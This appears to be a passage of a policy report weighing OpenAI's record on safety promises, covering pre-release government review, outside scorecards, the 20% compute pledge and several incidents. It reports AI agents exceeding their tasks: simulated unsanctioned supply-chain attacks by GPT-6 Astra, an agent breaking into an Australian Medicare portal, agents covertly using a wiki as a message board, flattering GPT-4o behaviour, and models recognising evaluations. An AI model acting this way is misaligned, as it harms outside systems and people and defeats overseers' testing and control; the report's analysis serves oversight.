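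It is doubtful that OpenAI had a free choice. Earlier that month, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign access to two of its best models, which led the company to take them offline. OpenAI therefore knew what might happen if it refused. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had described the government's approach as a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, complained that the informal system had no consistent rules. Critics argued that officials could favour one company over another because there were no published criteria and no appeal.

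OpenAI disliked the process too and said it should not become the "long-term default". But its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. He named the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director, who were political appointees rather than testers. CAISI supplied technical evidence, and officials above it decided when OpenAI could release the model to the public.

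OpenAI's cooperation is therefore weaker evidence of voluntary restraint than the 13-day wait might suggest. It does show that government testing can affect a launch when someone with power over the company wants to see the results first. Testing under the memorandum alone had never visibly affected one.

### GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks

UK AISI published its most critical finding about an OpenAI model on 28 September 2026. It found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the target relies on.

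The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (automated filters for dangerous cyber activity) switched off, the pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on a target outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were simulated, so no real system was harmed.

UK AISI had reason to value that precaution. In another of its cyber tests in 2026, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute later tightened the security of its testing.

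The Astra result does not mean that the released product attacks outsiders in 29% of cyber tasks, because OpenAI's classifiers might have stopped some of the attacks and UK AISI had set up situations in which the behaviour could appear. Astra's higher figure than Sol's may also partly reflect ability rather than willingness to break the rules, since a more skilful model will complete more of the attacks it starts.

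Another difficulty is that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. OpenAI reported that when Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for deliberate underperformance, it found clear signs in 52% of samples that the model suspected its alignment was being evaluated. If Astra recognised the simulation, it might have behaved better than it would in real work, or treated the targets as fair game because they were not real.

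Even with these reservations, the finding is important because OpenAI's own test had the opposite result. In that test, which was based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra behaved far better than Sol, but UK AISI used different situations and found that Astra behaved worse than Sol.

Both results can be correct, because OpenAI's test closely followed one known failure and UK AISI looked for a related failure elsewhere. A company's own tests are likely to be weakest on problems it has not thought of, which is the main practical reason for letting outsiders choose their own tests.

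OpenAI gave UK AISI the access that made this finding possible, and the institute published it while OpenAI was still rolling out Astra, its flagship model. Any approval rights OpenAI may hold over pre-release results did not prevent publication. However, the rollout had begun on 3 September, so the first customers had been able to use Astra for 25 days before they could read the finding.

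## How outside assessors scored OpenAI

OpenAI came first or second in three outside assessments of AI companies' safety commitments and practices, published in 2025 and 2026. But it scored 83% in one, a C in another and 33% in the third. The assessors looked at different evidence and held the companies to very different standards.

### The White House commitments study

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether 16 companies had done what they promised the US government. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase from the original text turned into a yes-or-no question. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company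 got a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met.

The researchers used evidence published up to 31 December 2024. They collected each company's main documents and used an AI search service to find more. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%, the highest score. Anthropic met 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22. The mean was 53.3%, and Apple, which signed a year after OpenAI, came last with 13.3%. OpenAI missed five indicators:

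| Indicator | Why OpenAI got no point | Companies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Insider threat detection programme | The researchers found no evidence of one | 2 of 16 |
| Report limitations | The o1 system card covers safety challenges but does not fully describe the model's limitations | 12 of 16 |
| Report domains of appropriate use | OpenAI's usage policies list only prohibited uses | 12 of 16 |
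| Empower trust and safety teams | OpenAI described its Safety and Security Committee but no trust and safety team | 2 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand AI | A $2 million fund with Microsoft covered AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations and impact | 0 of 16 |

To get the point for trust and safety teams, a company had to name such a team and show that it had enough resources and authority. OpenAI did not get the point because its documents did not describe a team like this, and its board committee did not count. The result does not show that OpenAI had weakened a team.

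The two reporting failures are more revealing because public reporting is the only one of the eight commitments in which the companies promised to publish information. Missing documents therefore break the promise itself. OpenAI met five of the seven indicators for this commitment, while Anthropic met all seven and Amazon, Google, IBM and Nvidia met six each. OpenAI had the best overall score but was only slightly above average on this commitment, which is the easiest for outsiders to check.

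### Why the weighting matters less than the evidence rules

The eight commitments have between two and seven indicators each, and those with more indicators count for more in the overall score. Public reporting has seven and third-party reporting, which covers rewards for outsiders who find flaws, has two, so public reporting has three and a half times the weight.

Giving the eight commitments equal weight hardly changes OpenAI's result. It scored 100% on four commitments (red teaming, information sharing, third-party reporting and watermarking), 75% on societal risk research, 71.4% on public reporting, and 66.7% each on the security of model weights and on society's greatest challenges. The average of these scores is about 85%. Equal weighting lowers Anthropic's result from 80% to 77%, mainly because it scored zero on society's greatest challenges.

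OpenAI finished first, but only one indicator ahead of Anthropic. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 scores, an average of about seven per company, so one different decision could have produced a tie. It is much harder to attribute OpenAI's nine-indicator lead over the average company to the scorers' judgement.

Some companies also got points for commitments that did not apply to them. Anthropic received all four watermarking points because it makes no audio or image models, while OpenAI had to earn them. Without those four indicators, Anthropic would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77%, so this rule made OpenAI's lead look smaller than it was.

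Wang and colleagues accepted as evidence only what companies had published themselves, excluding news reports, leaks and outside analysis. They argued that this was fair because each company could control its own score. But a company could also lose a point for a measure it kept private. For example, OpenAI may well have had a programme to detect insider threats in 2024 without disclosing it, since companies have security reasons not to describe one.

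Companies did not lose points for behaviour that contradicted a commitment. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers chose this approach because the commitments are vague and they wanted a consistent minimum standard. They acknowledged that a company's practices are hard to judge as a whole, which made them question whether such general commitments mean much.

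OpenAI benefited from this leniency in several places. It received three of its four points on information sharing wholly or partly for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it co-founded, although the researchers cited no specific information that OpenAI had shared. It received the fourth for agreeing to give the US AI Safety Institute access to models. It also received the point for advancing safety research because it had written the Preparedness Framework, which is a company policy rather than research.

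The researchers also judged each company mainly on its flagship model as of the end of 2024. For OpenAI they relied on the o1 system card, so the late scorecard for GPT-4o did not lower OpenAI's score. The missing system card for GPT-4.1 did not count either, because it came after the cut-off.

OpenAI's score of 83.3% means that by the end of 2024 it had documented 25 of the 30 steps the researchers looked for. That is evidence of compliance, and most signatories had documented much less. But a company could get the same score while breaking some of the same commitments, so the score is not the share of its promises that OpenAI kept.

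The study also cannot show that the commitments changed what OpenAI did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while the eight that signed that September scored 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to comply, so the researchers suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers far more than the White House commitments. For the summer 2026 edition, staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains for nine companies, using company documents, news reports, test results and a survey of the companies. A panel of seven outside experts then gave each company a grade from A to F in each domain, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

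OpenAI came second with 2.28 points on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, behind Anthropic with 2.66 and ahead of Google DeepMind with 2.01. Its grade is a C in the scorecard and in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), but a C+ in one passage of the index. The C is probably right, because the institute seems to round down. It gave Anthropic a C+ for 2.66, just below the 2.7 that a B- is worth. By that rule, OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points.

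The letter was lower than in the winter 2025 edition, when OpenAI had a C+. Over a full year its score rose, from 2.10 in the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Its grades moved in both directions:

| Domain | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C | C+ |
| Current harms | B | C |
| Safety frameworks | C | C+ |
| Existential safety | F | D+ |
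| Governance and accountability | C- | C |
| Information sharing | B | B- |

OpenAI's score for current harms may have fallen partly because the institute added two indicators to that domain in 2026, one on safety incidents and one on military use. Reviewers also cited a wrongful-death lawsuit against OpenAI.

OpenAI led in risk assessment, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind got the same letter grade. The institute credited OpenAI's broad set of tests and varied outside testers, and two reviewers singled out the range of risks it covered. This suggests that OpenAI put more than minimal effort into its system cards. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only two companies to publish a whistleblowing policy, though reviewers thought OpenAI's record did not match its policy.

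The panel mainly criticized who makes decisions and when testing happens. Reviewers objected to leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and saw the framework's exception for competitors' releases as a retreat from earlier commitments. They also noted that OpenAI pays some of its outside testers, which limits their independence. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI set measurable thresholds, promise to notify the authorities when a model crosses one, and assess the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely.

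The last of these recommendations came from OpenAI's own survey answer, in which OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The panel could criticise this timing because OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside tests related to internal use.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so when the panel criticised OpenAI's weakened pause commitments, it could not consider the July intrusion at Hugging Face or the training pauses of August and September. A later edition could credit OpenAI for pausing, mark it down for the failures that led to the pauses, or both.

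The grades also partly reflect the institute's own views on policy. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. One panel member leads Encode, whose general counsel had publicly rejected OpenAI's reading of its own framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but it keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much any one reviewer affected the result.

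### SaferAI's rating of the Preparedness Framework

Few outside assessments examine whether companies, including OpenAI, follow their own frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes this partly to how new most frameworks are, the lack of public information and the absence of standardised external audits. The closest substitute, though less useful, is a detailed rating of what the frameworks promise.

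*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the published frameworks of 12 companies. The study was done for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave equal weight to four areas. It did not consider system cards or other evidence of practice, and it scored phrases such as "may consider" lower than firm commitments.

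OpenAI scored 33%, one point behind Anthropic and well above the median of 18%.

| Area | OpenAI | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 32% | 16% | OpenAI, 32% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 28% | 17% | OpenAI, 28% |
| Treating risks | 38% | 21% | Anthropic, 41% |
| Governing risks | 35% | 20% | Anthropic, 49% |

OpenAI did best at identifying risks partly because its framework divides the danger of autonomous models into specific abilities, such as long-range autonomy and deliberate underperformance on tests. The framework also gives general criteria for deciding which risks to track, but the researchers found no explanation of why the risks it leaves out fail those criteria.

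None of the 12 companies had committed to a process for finding entirely new kinds of risk, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. OpenAI also did not describe an executive in charge of risk, a role that Anthropic had documented in detail. The researchers concluded that vague commitments make it hard to determine "whether commitments have been kept".

The rating has the opposite weakness to the White House study. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework as written, so a company could score well for a promise it later ignored. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results. A company with good private safeguards but a short public document would score badly.

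### Why the scores differ

| | Wang and colleagues | Future of Life Institute | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they scored | Steps the company had documented | Policies, practices and outcomes | The text of the safety framework |
| Standard | A minimum reading of each commitment | Expert judgement of good performance | Risk management in high-risk industries |
| Evidence from outside the company | Excluded | Included | Excluded |
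| OpenAI's score | 83.3% | 2.28 (C) | 33% |
| OpenAI's rank | 1st of 16 | 2nd of 9 | 2nd of 12 |
| Highest score | OpenAI, 83.3% | Anthropic, 2.66 | Anthropic, 34% |

SaferAI's researchers scored companies against a standard they chose, and a company could rank second while meeting a third of it because no other company did much better. The researchers acknowledged that this standard may be unfair to a young industry, so they also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision for each criterion from any of the 12 frameworks. The result was 54%, a level that existing commitments show to be feasible, and OpenAI scored 21 points below it.

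The assessors also disagreed about whether to reward a document for existing or for being good enough. The Preparedness Framework earned OpenAI the full point for advancing safety research in the White House study, but the institute's panel gave the framework a C+ and SaferAI's researchers 33%. OpenAI had replaced the beta with version 2 between the first assessment and the other two, but this cannot explain most of the gap, because the first researchers did not assess the framework's quality.

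Other companies' positions varied even more between assessments. Microsoft scored 73.3% on the White House commitments and 18% for its framework. Meta came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in the SaferAI rating because it described threats in more detail and made firmer commitments to monitor released models. Google DeepMind was well ahead of Meta in the AI Safety Index, which also counts research and testing.

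OpenAI's high rank in all three assessments is good evidence that it documents its safety work better than most competitors. The evidence is weaker than three fully separate results would be, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks domain, although its own panel decided the grades. All three groups depended heavily on what OpenAI chose to publish, and none could inspect its internal records.

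## The documented shortfalls, and whether kept promises offset them

OpenAI's record includes late and missing system cards, shortened testing, the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and the Hugging Face intrusion. Four further shortfalls became public between 2024 and 2026. Journalists uncovered the first two, OpenAI itself explained the third, and the Australian government announced the fourth. Only the first involved a specific written safety pledge.

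### The 20% computing pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power, mainly specialised chips, that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not any it acquired later.

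The announcement is unclear about who would get the 20%. OpenAI introduced the team and its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and in the same sentence promised the 20% "to this effort". Later, it called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute.

In May 2024 the team's two leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded it. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it had never received anything close to 20% (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It got far less through the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One source said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling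 for compute". Tech Brew, citing a New Yorker investigation, put the team's share at around 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. In a letter to US senators that summer, the company said the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and that it was still upholding that commitment. The line about many teams gives this some support. But the original pledge was for superintelligence alignment, and "safety efforts" could include much more, such as stopping today's ChatGPT from giving harmful answers.

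The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI may yet meet the literal pledge. In October 2026 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that alignment work now used a "low double-digit percentage" of the company's computing power, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If OpenAI's capacity has grown tenfold since July 2023, 10% of today's total equals everything it had then. The most demanding reading of the pledge requires a fifth of the 2023 capacity for four years, and at that rate OpenAI could deliver that much in under ten months.

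Outsiders cannot check this without the July 2023 total and an account of what OpenAI has spent since. They have much better evidence that the team at the centre of the announcement did not get the resources its members had good reason to expect.

### The exit agreements

Kahn also described the agreements that OpenAI required departing staff to sign. A clause let the company take back vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, from anyone who criticised OpenAI or even acknowledged the clause. Staff had heard that they would lose their equity if they refused to sign.

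After Vox reported the terms in May 2024, Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and was correcting its paperwork. OpenAI later told the senators it had assured current and former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whatever they had signed. The senators had also asked about tender offers, in which staff can sell their shares, because OpenAI could punish critics by excluding them. OpenAI answered by repeating its assurance about vested equity.

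None of OpenAI's written safety promises clearly ruled out these terms, so strictly speaking the terms did not break a commitment. They matter because staff are often the only people who can say whether OpenAI kept an internal promise. Kahn's sources on the 20% pledge spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their equity or both.

OpenAI has since given staff a formal route for complaints. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers AI safety concerns and lists retaliation as misconduct. In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also promised to track and investigate reports that it had violated the framework. These are improvements, but nobody knows what former staff kept to themselves before May 2024.

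### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew it three days later and published an explanation on 2 May. According to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025), the company said its internal experts spend significant time with each new model before launch to catch problems that other tests miss. Roth reported in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* that some of these experts had found this model "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway. The company thought changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data might have contributed.

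Neither the Preparedness Framework nor the White House commitments clearly required OpenAI to hold the update back. Flattery is not one of the framework's severe risks, and the White House commitments on testing apply to models more powerful than the industry frontier. But a check that OpenAI describes as part of its process failed. The testers noticed a problem, and the company was free to overrule them, as it is with the Safety Advisory Group, whose decisions matter far more.

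OpenAI responded well once users had the model. It withdrew the update quickly and admitted that its own testers had raised doubts.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released:

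- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally, after reviewing past training and test runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.
- Almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff found the email. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.
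- On 19 September, the prime minister's office learned of the breach.

OpenAI therefore waited at least 29 days after recording the incident. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, but the agent had read internal program files and created a small test file on the server.

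Kwon opened his evidence to the inquiry on 6 October with an apology, The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said OpenAI now notifies those affected even when its information is incomplete, and that it had alerted the New South Wales government to a more recent breach within 48 hours.

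The delay did not clearly break any promise. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders, but a minor intrusion may not qualify. Kwon said the company had been trying to devise a standard for its "voluntary actions". The same gap had appeared days earlier, when Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had stayed quiet for weeks about agents using the wiki as a message board. The EU code that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki incident did not clearly fit either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

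OpenAI soon adopted disclosure deadlines. By 18 September, Australian officials were discussing news reports that it would publicly disclose some incidents within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Counted from 12 August, the longer deadline would have fallen on 28 August, 13 days before OpenAI sent its email. The new deadlines are specific enough for outsiders to detect another such delay.

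### What OpenAI rewrote in April 2025

Two changes in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework weakened earlier promises without breaking them. The first removed persuasion from the risks that can block a release. Under the beta version, OpenAI would have rated a model high for persuasion if its content was as effective as a "country-wide change agent", which the company thought could dramatically affect elections. It would have rated a model critical if the model could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Either rating would have barred release if it remained after safeguards.

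OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI argued that many of the problems persuasion raises need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work on standards and state laws for tracing the origin of AI-generated content. Because the framework's definition of severe harm covers only physical and economic damage, the use of a model to swing a national election might not qualify.

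OpenAI had rated none of its released models above medium for persuasion, so its published ratings give no evidence that it needed the change to release a particular model. A later model might have reached high, however.

The second change is the exception for when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. The exception has strict conditions, including a public announcement.

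Another passage, which has no such conditions, lists four considerations for the Safety Advisory Group when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. One is the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about rivals' safeguards. A competitor's lower standards could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without any announcement. OpenAI made a similar comparison in August 2025, when it argued that gpt-oss would add little to the risk from other open models. It had rated gpt-oss below High, however, and did not need the exception.

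OpenAI had called the beta a "living document" from the start, and it published the new text with its reasons for the changes. These revisions are better counted as changes to its promises than as breaches, but they still made the promises less valuable to anyone who had relied on them.

### Counting promises

Counting promises kept and broken, the simplest way to weigh a mixed record, ignores the size of each promise. OpenAI kept its promise to put safeguards against biological misuse in place before releasing ChatGPT agent, and the 20% pledge is counted as broken because of how OpenAI treated the team. Scoring these as one kept and one broken treats a set of filters for one product as equal to a fifth of the company's computing power.

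The result also depends on how the assessor divides up the promises. OpenAI presented the GPT-4o system card as consistent with its White House commitments and included its Preparedness Framework results in it, so the card could count as one kept promise or two. A company can also improve its score by making many promises that are easy to keep.

A fixed list makes it harder for an assessor to choose only the cases that suit an argument. Wang and colleagues used such a list when they gave OpenAI 83.3% on the White House commitments. But their score leaves out the 20% pledge, which OpenAI made separately in the same month as those commitments.

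### Comparing promises of the same kind

An assessor can instead weigh each broken promise only against kept promises of the same kind. Then the safeguards for ChatGPT agent do not offset the broken 20% pledge at all, because filters for dangerous biology questions are very weak evidence of whether OpenAI will pay for long-term research.

OpenAI protected both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex against misuse by customers, but it probably broke its framework by using GPT-5.3-Codex internally without the safeguards against misalignment. This suggests that OpenAI keeps its promises more reliably when they protect the public from customers than when they restrict its own internal work. The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents fit this pattern, since both involved models that OpenAI was running internally without its usual safeguards.

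No promise OpenAI kept offsets its failure to meet the 20% pledge. The company now uses a lot of computing power for monitoring, but it had not promised to do so beforehand, and monitoring is not research into controlling future systems.

This method gives more useful answers than a count, but it relies on the assessor's categories. A kept promise can't offset a shortfall if the categories are too narrow, and the method becomes a count again if they are too broad.

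### What OpenAI did when keeping its word was costly

A third approach is to look mainly at promises that required a sacrifice to keep. It draws on research into how governments convince one another that they mean what they say. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies this research to AI. Helen Toner, who co-wrote it, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

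CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. It describes four ways in which the cost can arise, and OpenAI's record has a plausible example of each:

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public commitment | The Preparedness Framework |
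| Sunk costs | At the start | Fine-tuning gpt-oss to simulate an attacker before release |
| Instalment costs | In the future, as it carries out the commitment | Continuous monitoring of its models |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the cost over time | Biology safeguards built for ChatGPT agent and reused for GPT-5 |

The scheme comes from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which found in experiments that all four mechanisms can make a sender more credible when costs are high. When costs were low, only reducible costs did so. Quek was studying international relations, so the results may not carry over to companies. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

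The 20% pledge publicly bound OpenAI to provide chips over time. But OpenAI had not defined how the 20% would be calculated, so it could dispute what the pledge required and avoid some of the consequences of breaking it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests asking how hard it is to send a signal successfully without doing what it implies, which it calls "fakeability". The pledge was easy to fake because OpenAI could use it to attract researchers from the day of the announcement, before the team had received any of the chips.

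The safeguards for ChatGPT agent were harder to fake because outsiders attacked them before the launch, but they did not visibly delay the product. On these two cases alone, the verdict is unfavourable, because OpenAI kept the promise that let it sell a product and apparently withheld chips when the other promise competed with its other work.

The record looks better in 2026, when OpenAI slowed work on Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Both decisions delayed its most important models. However, a sacrifice is good evidence of commitment only if a less committed company would have acted differently. After the Hugging Face intrusion, another escape could have brought lawsuits and new regulation, so even a company that cared little about safety had reason to stop. The brief's example of Anthropic is clearer evidence of commitment. Anthropic held back its Claude model until another company had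 released a similarly capable one, to avoid setting off a race.

The framework constrains OpenAI less than it first appears to, because the company can loosen the rules before they stop a release. The April 2025 changes drew criticism and lower marks from reviewers, but this hurt OpenAI much less than withholding a model would have.

### The case for offsetting

Kept promises can offset broken ones if the question is how OpenAI is likely to behave next time. Each promise is then a piece of evidence about the company, and its weight depends on how differently a committed and an uncommitted company would act. Some invented probabilities show how this works:

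| What the company does | Chance if committed to safety | Chance if not | Effect on the odds that it is committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps an easy promise | 99% | 95% | Multiplied by 1.04 |
| Keeps a costly promise | 90% | 30% | Multiplied by 3 |
| Breaks a costly promise | 10% | 70% | Divided by 7 |

Suppose an observer starts with even odds that the company is committed. If the company keeps ten easy promises and breaks one hard one, the probability falls to about 18%. If it keeps two hard promises and breaks one, the probability rises to about 56%. Kept promises can therefore offset a broken one, but a long list of published documents does so far less than a few hard decisions. The calculation treats each promise as separate evidence, which overcounts the evidence in the company's favour when one decision fulfils several promises.

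A practical argument also supports giving credit for kept promises. If one failure cancelled all credit, a company that had already failed would gain nothing from keeping its other promises, and a company that promised nothing would have no failures on its record. After the ChatGPT agent launch, a commentator in Information Age's *Is the new ChatGPT agent really a weapons risk?* asked about companies building similar models and "saying nothing at all" about the risks.

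An assessor who counted only incidents would give OpenAI a worse score for looking for them. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it. By then the company had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more.

### The case against offsetting

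The strongest objection to offsetting broken promises with kept ones is that keeping one safety rule does not repair the damage from breaking another. Some rules also exist to prevent an event that must not happen even once. OpenAI published its long and mostly candid GPT-5.6 system card on 9 July 2026. Two days later, agents running partly on GPT-5.6 Sol began breaking into Hugging Face. Even a card twice as thorough would not have protected Hugging Face.

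A company can also keep most of its safety commitments and still run a large risk. If it has ten essential safety rules and keeps each with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it has about a 40% chance of breaking at least one, even though an assessor would score it at 95%. This calculation exaggerates the danger where safeguards overlap, because a second safeguard may catch what the first misses. Overlap helps less when one mistake disables several safeguards at once, as happened when OpenAI switched off safeguards for testing and did not monitor the research model.

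A promise is also owed to particular people. Services Australia needed to hear about the flaw in its portal sooner, and OpenAI's biology safeguards did not make up for the delay. Publishing system cards did not help the Superalignment researchers run their experiments.

Even if OpenAI's costly decisions in 2026 convinced everyone that it was committed to safety, it could still misjudge what a model can do, as it did before the Hugging Face intrusion. Good intentions make deliberate rule-breaking less likely, but they protect much less against mistakes. For rules about containing a Critical model, outsiders would still need to check the safeguards directly, however many other promises OpenAI had kept.
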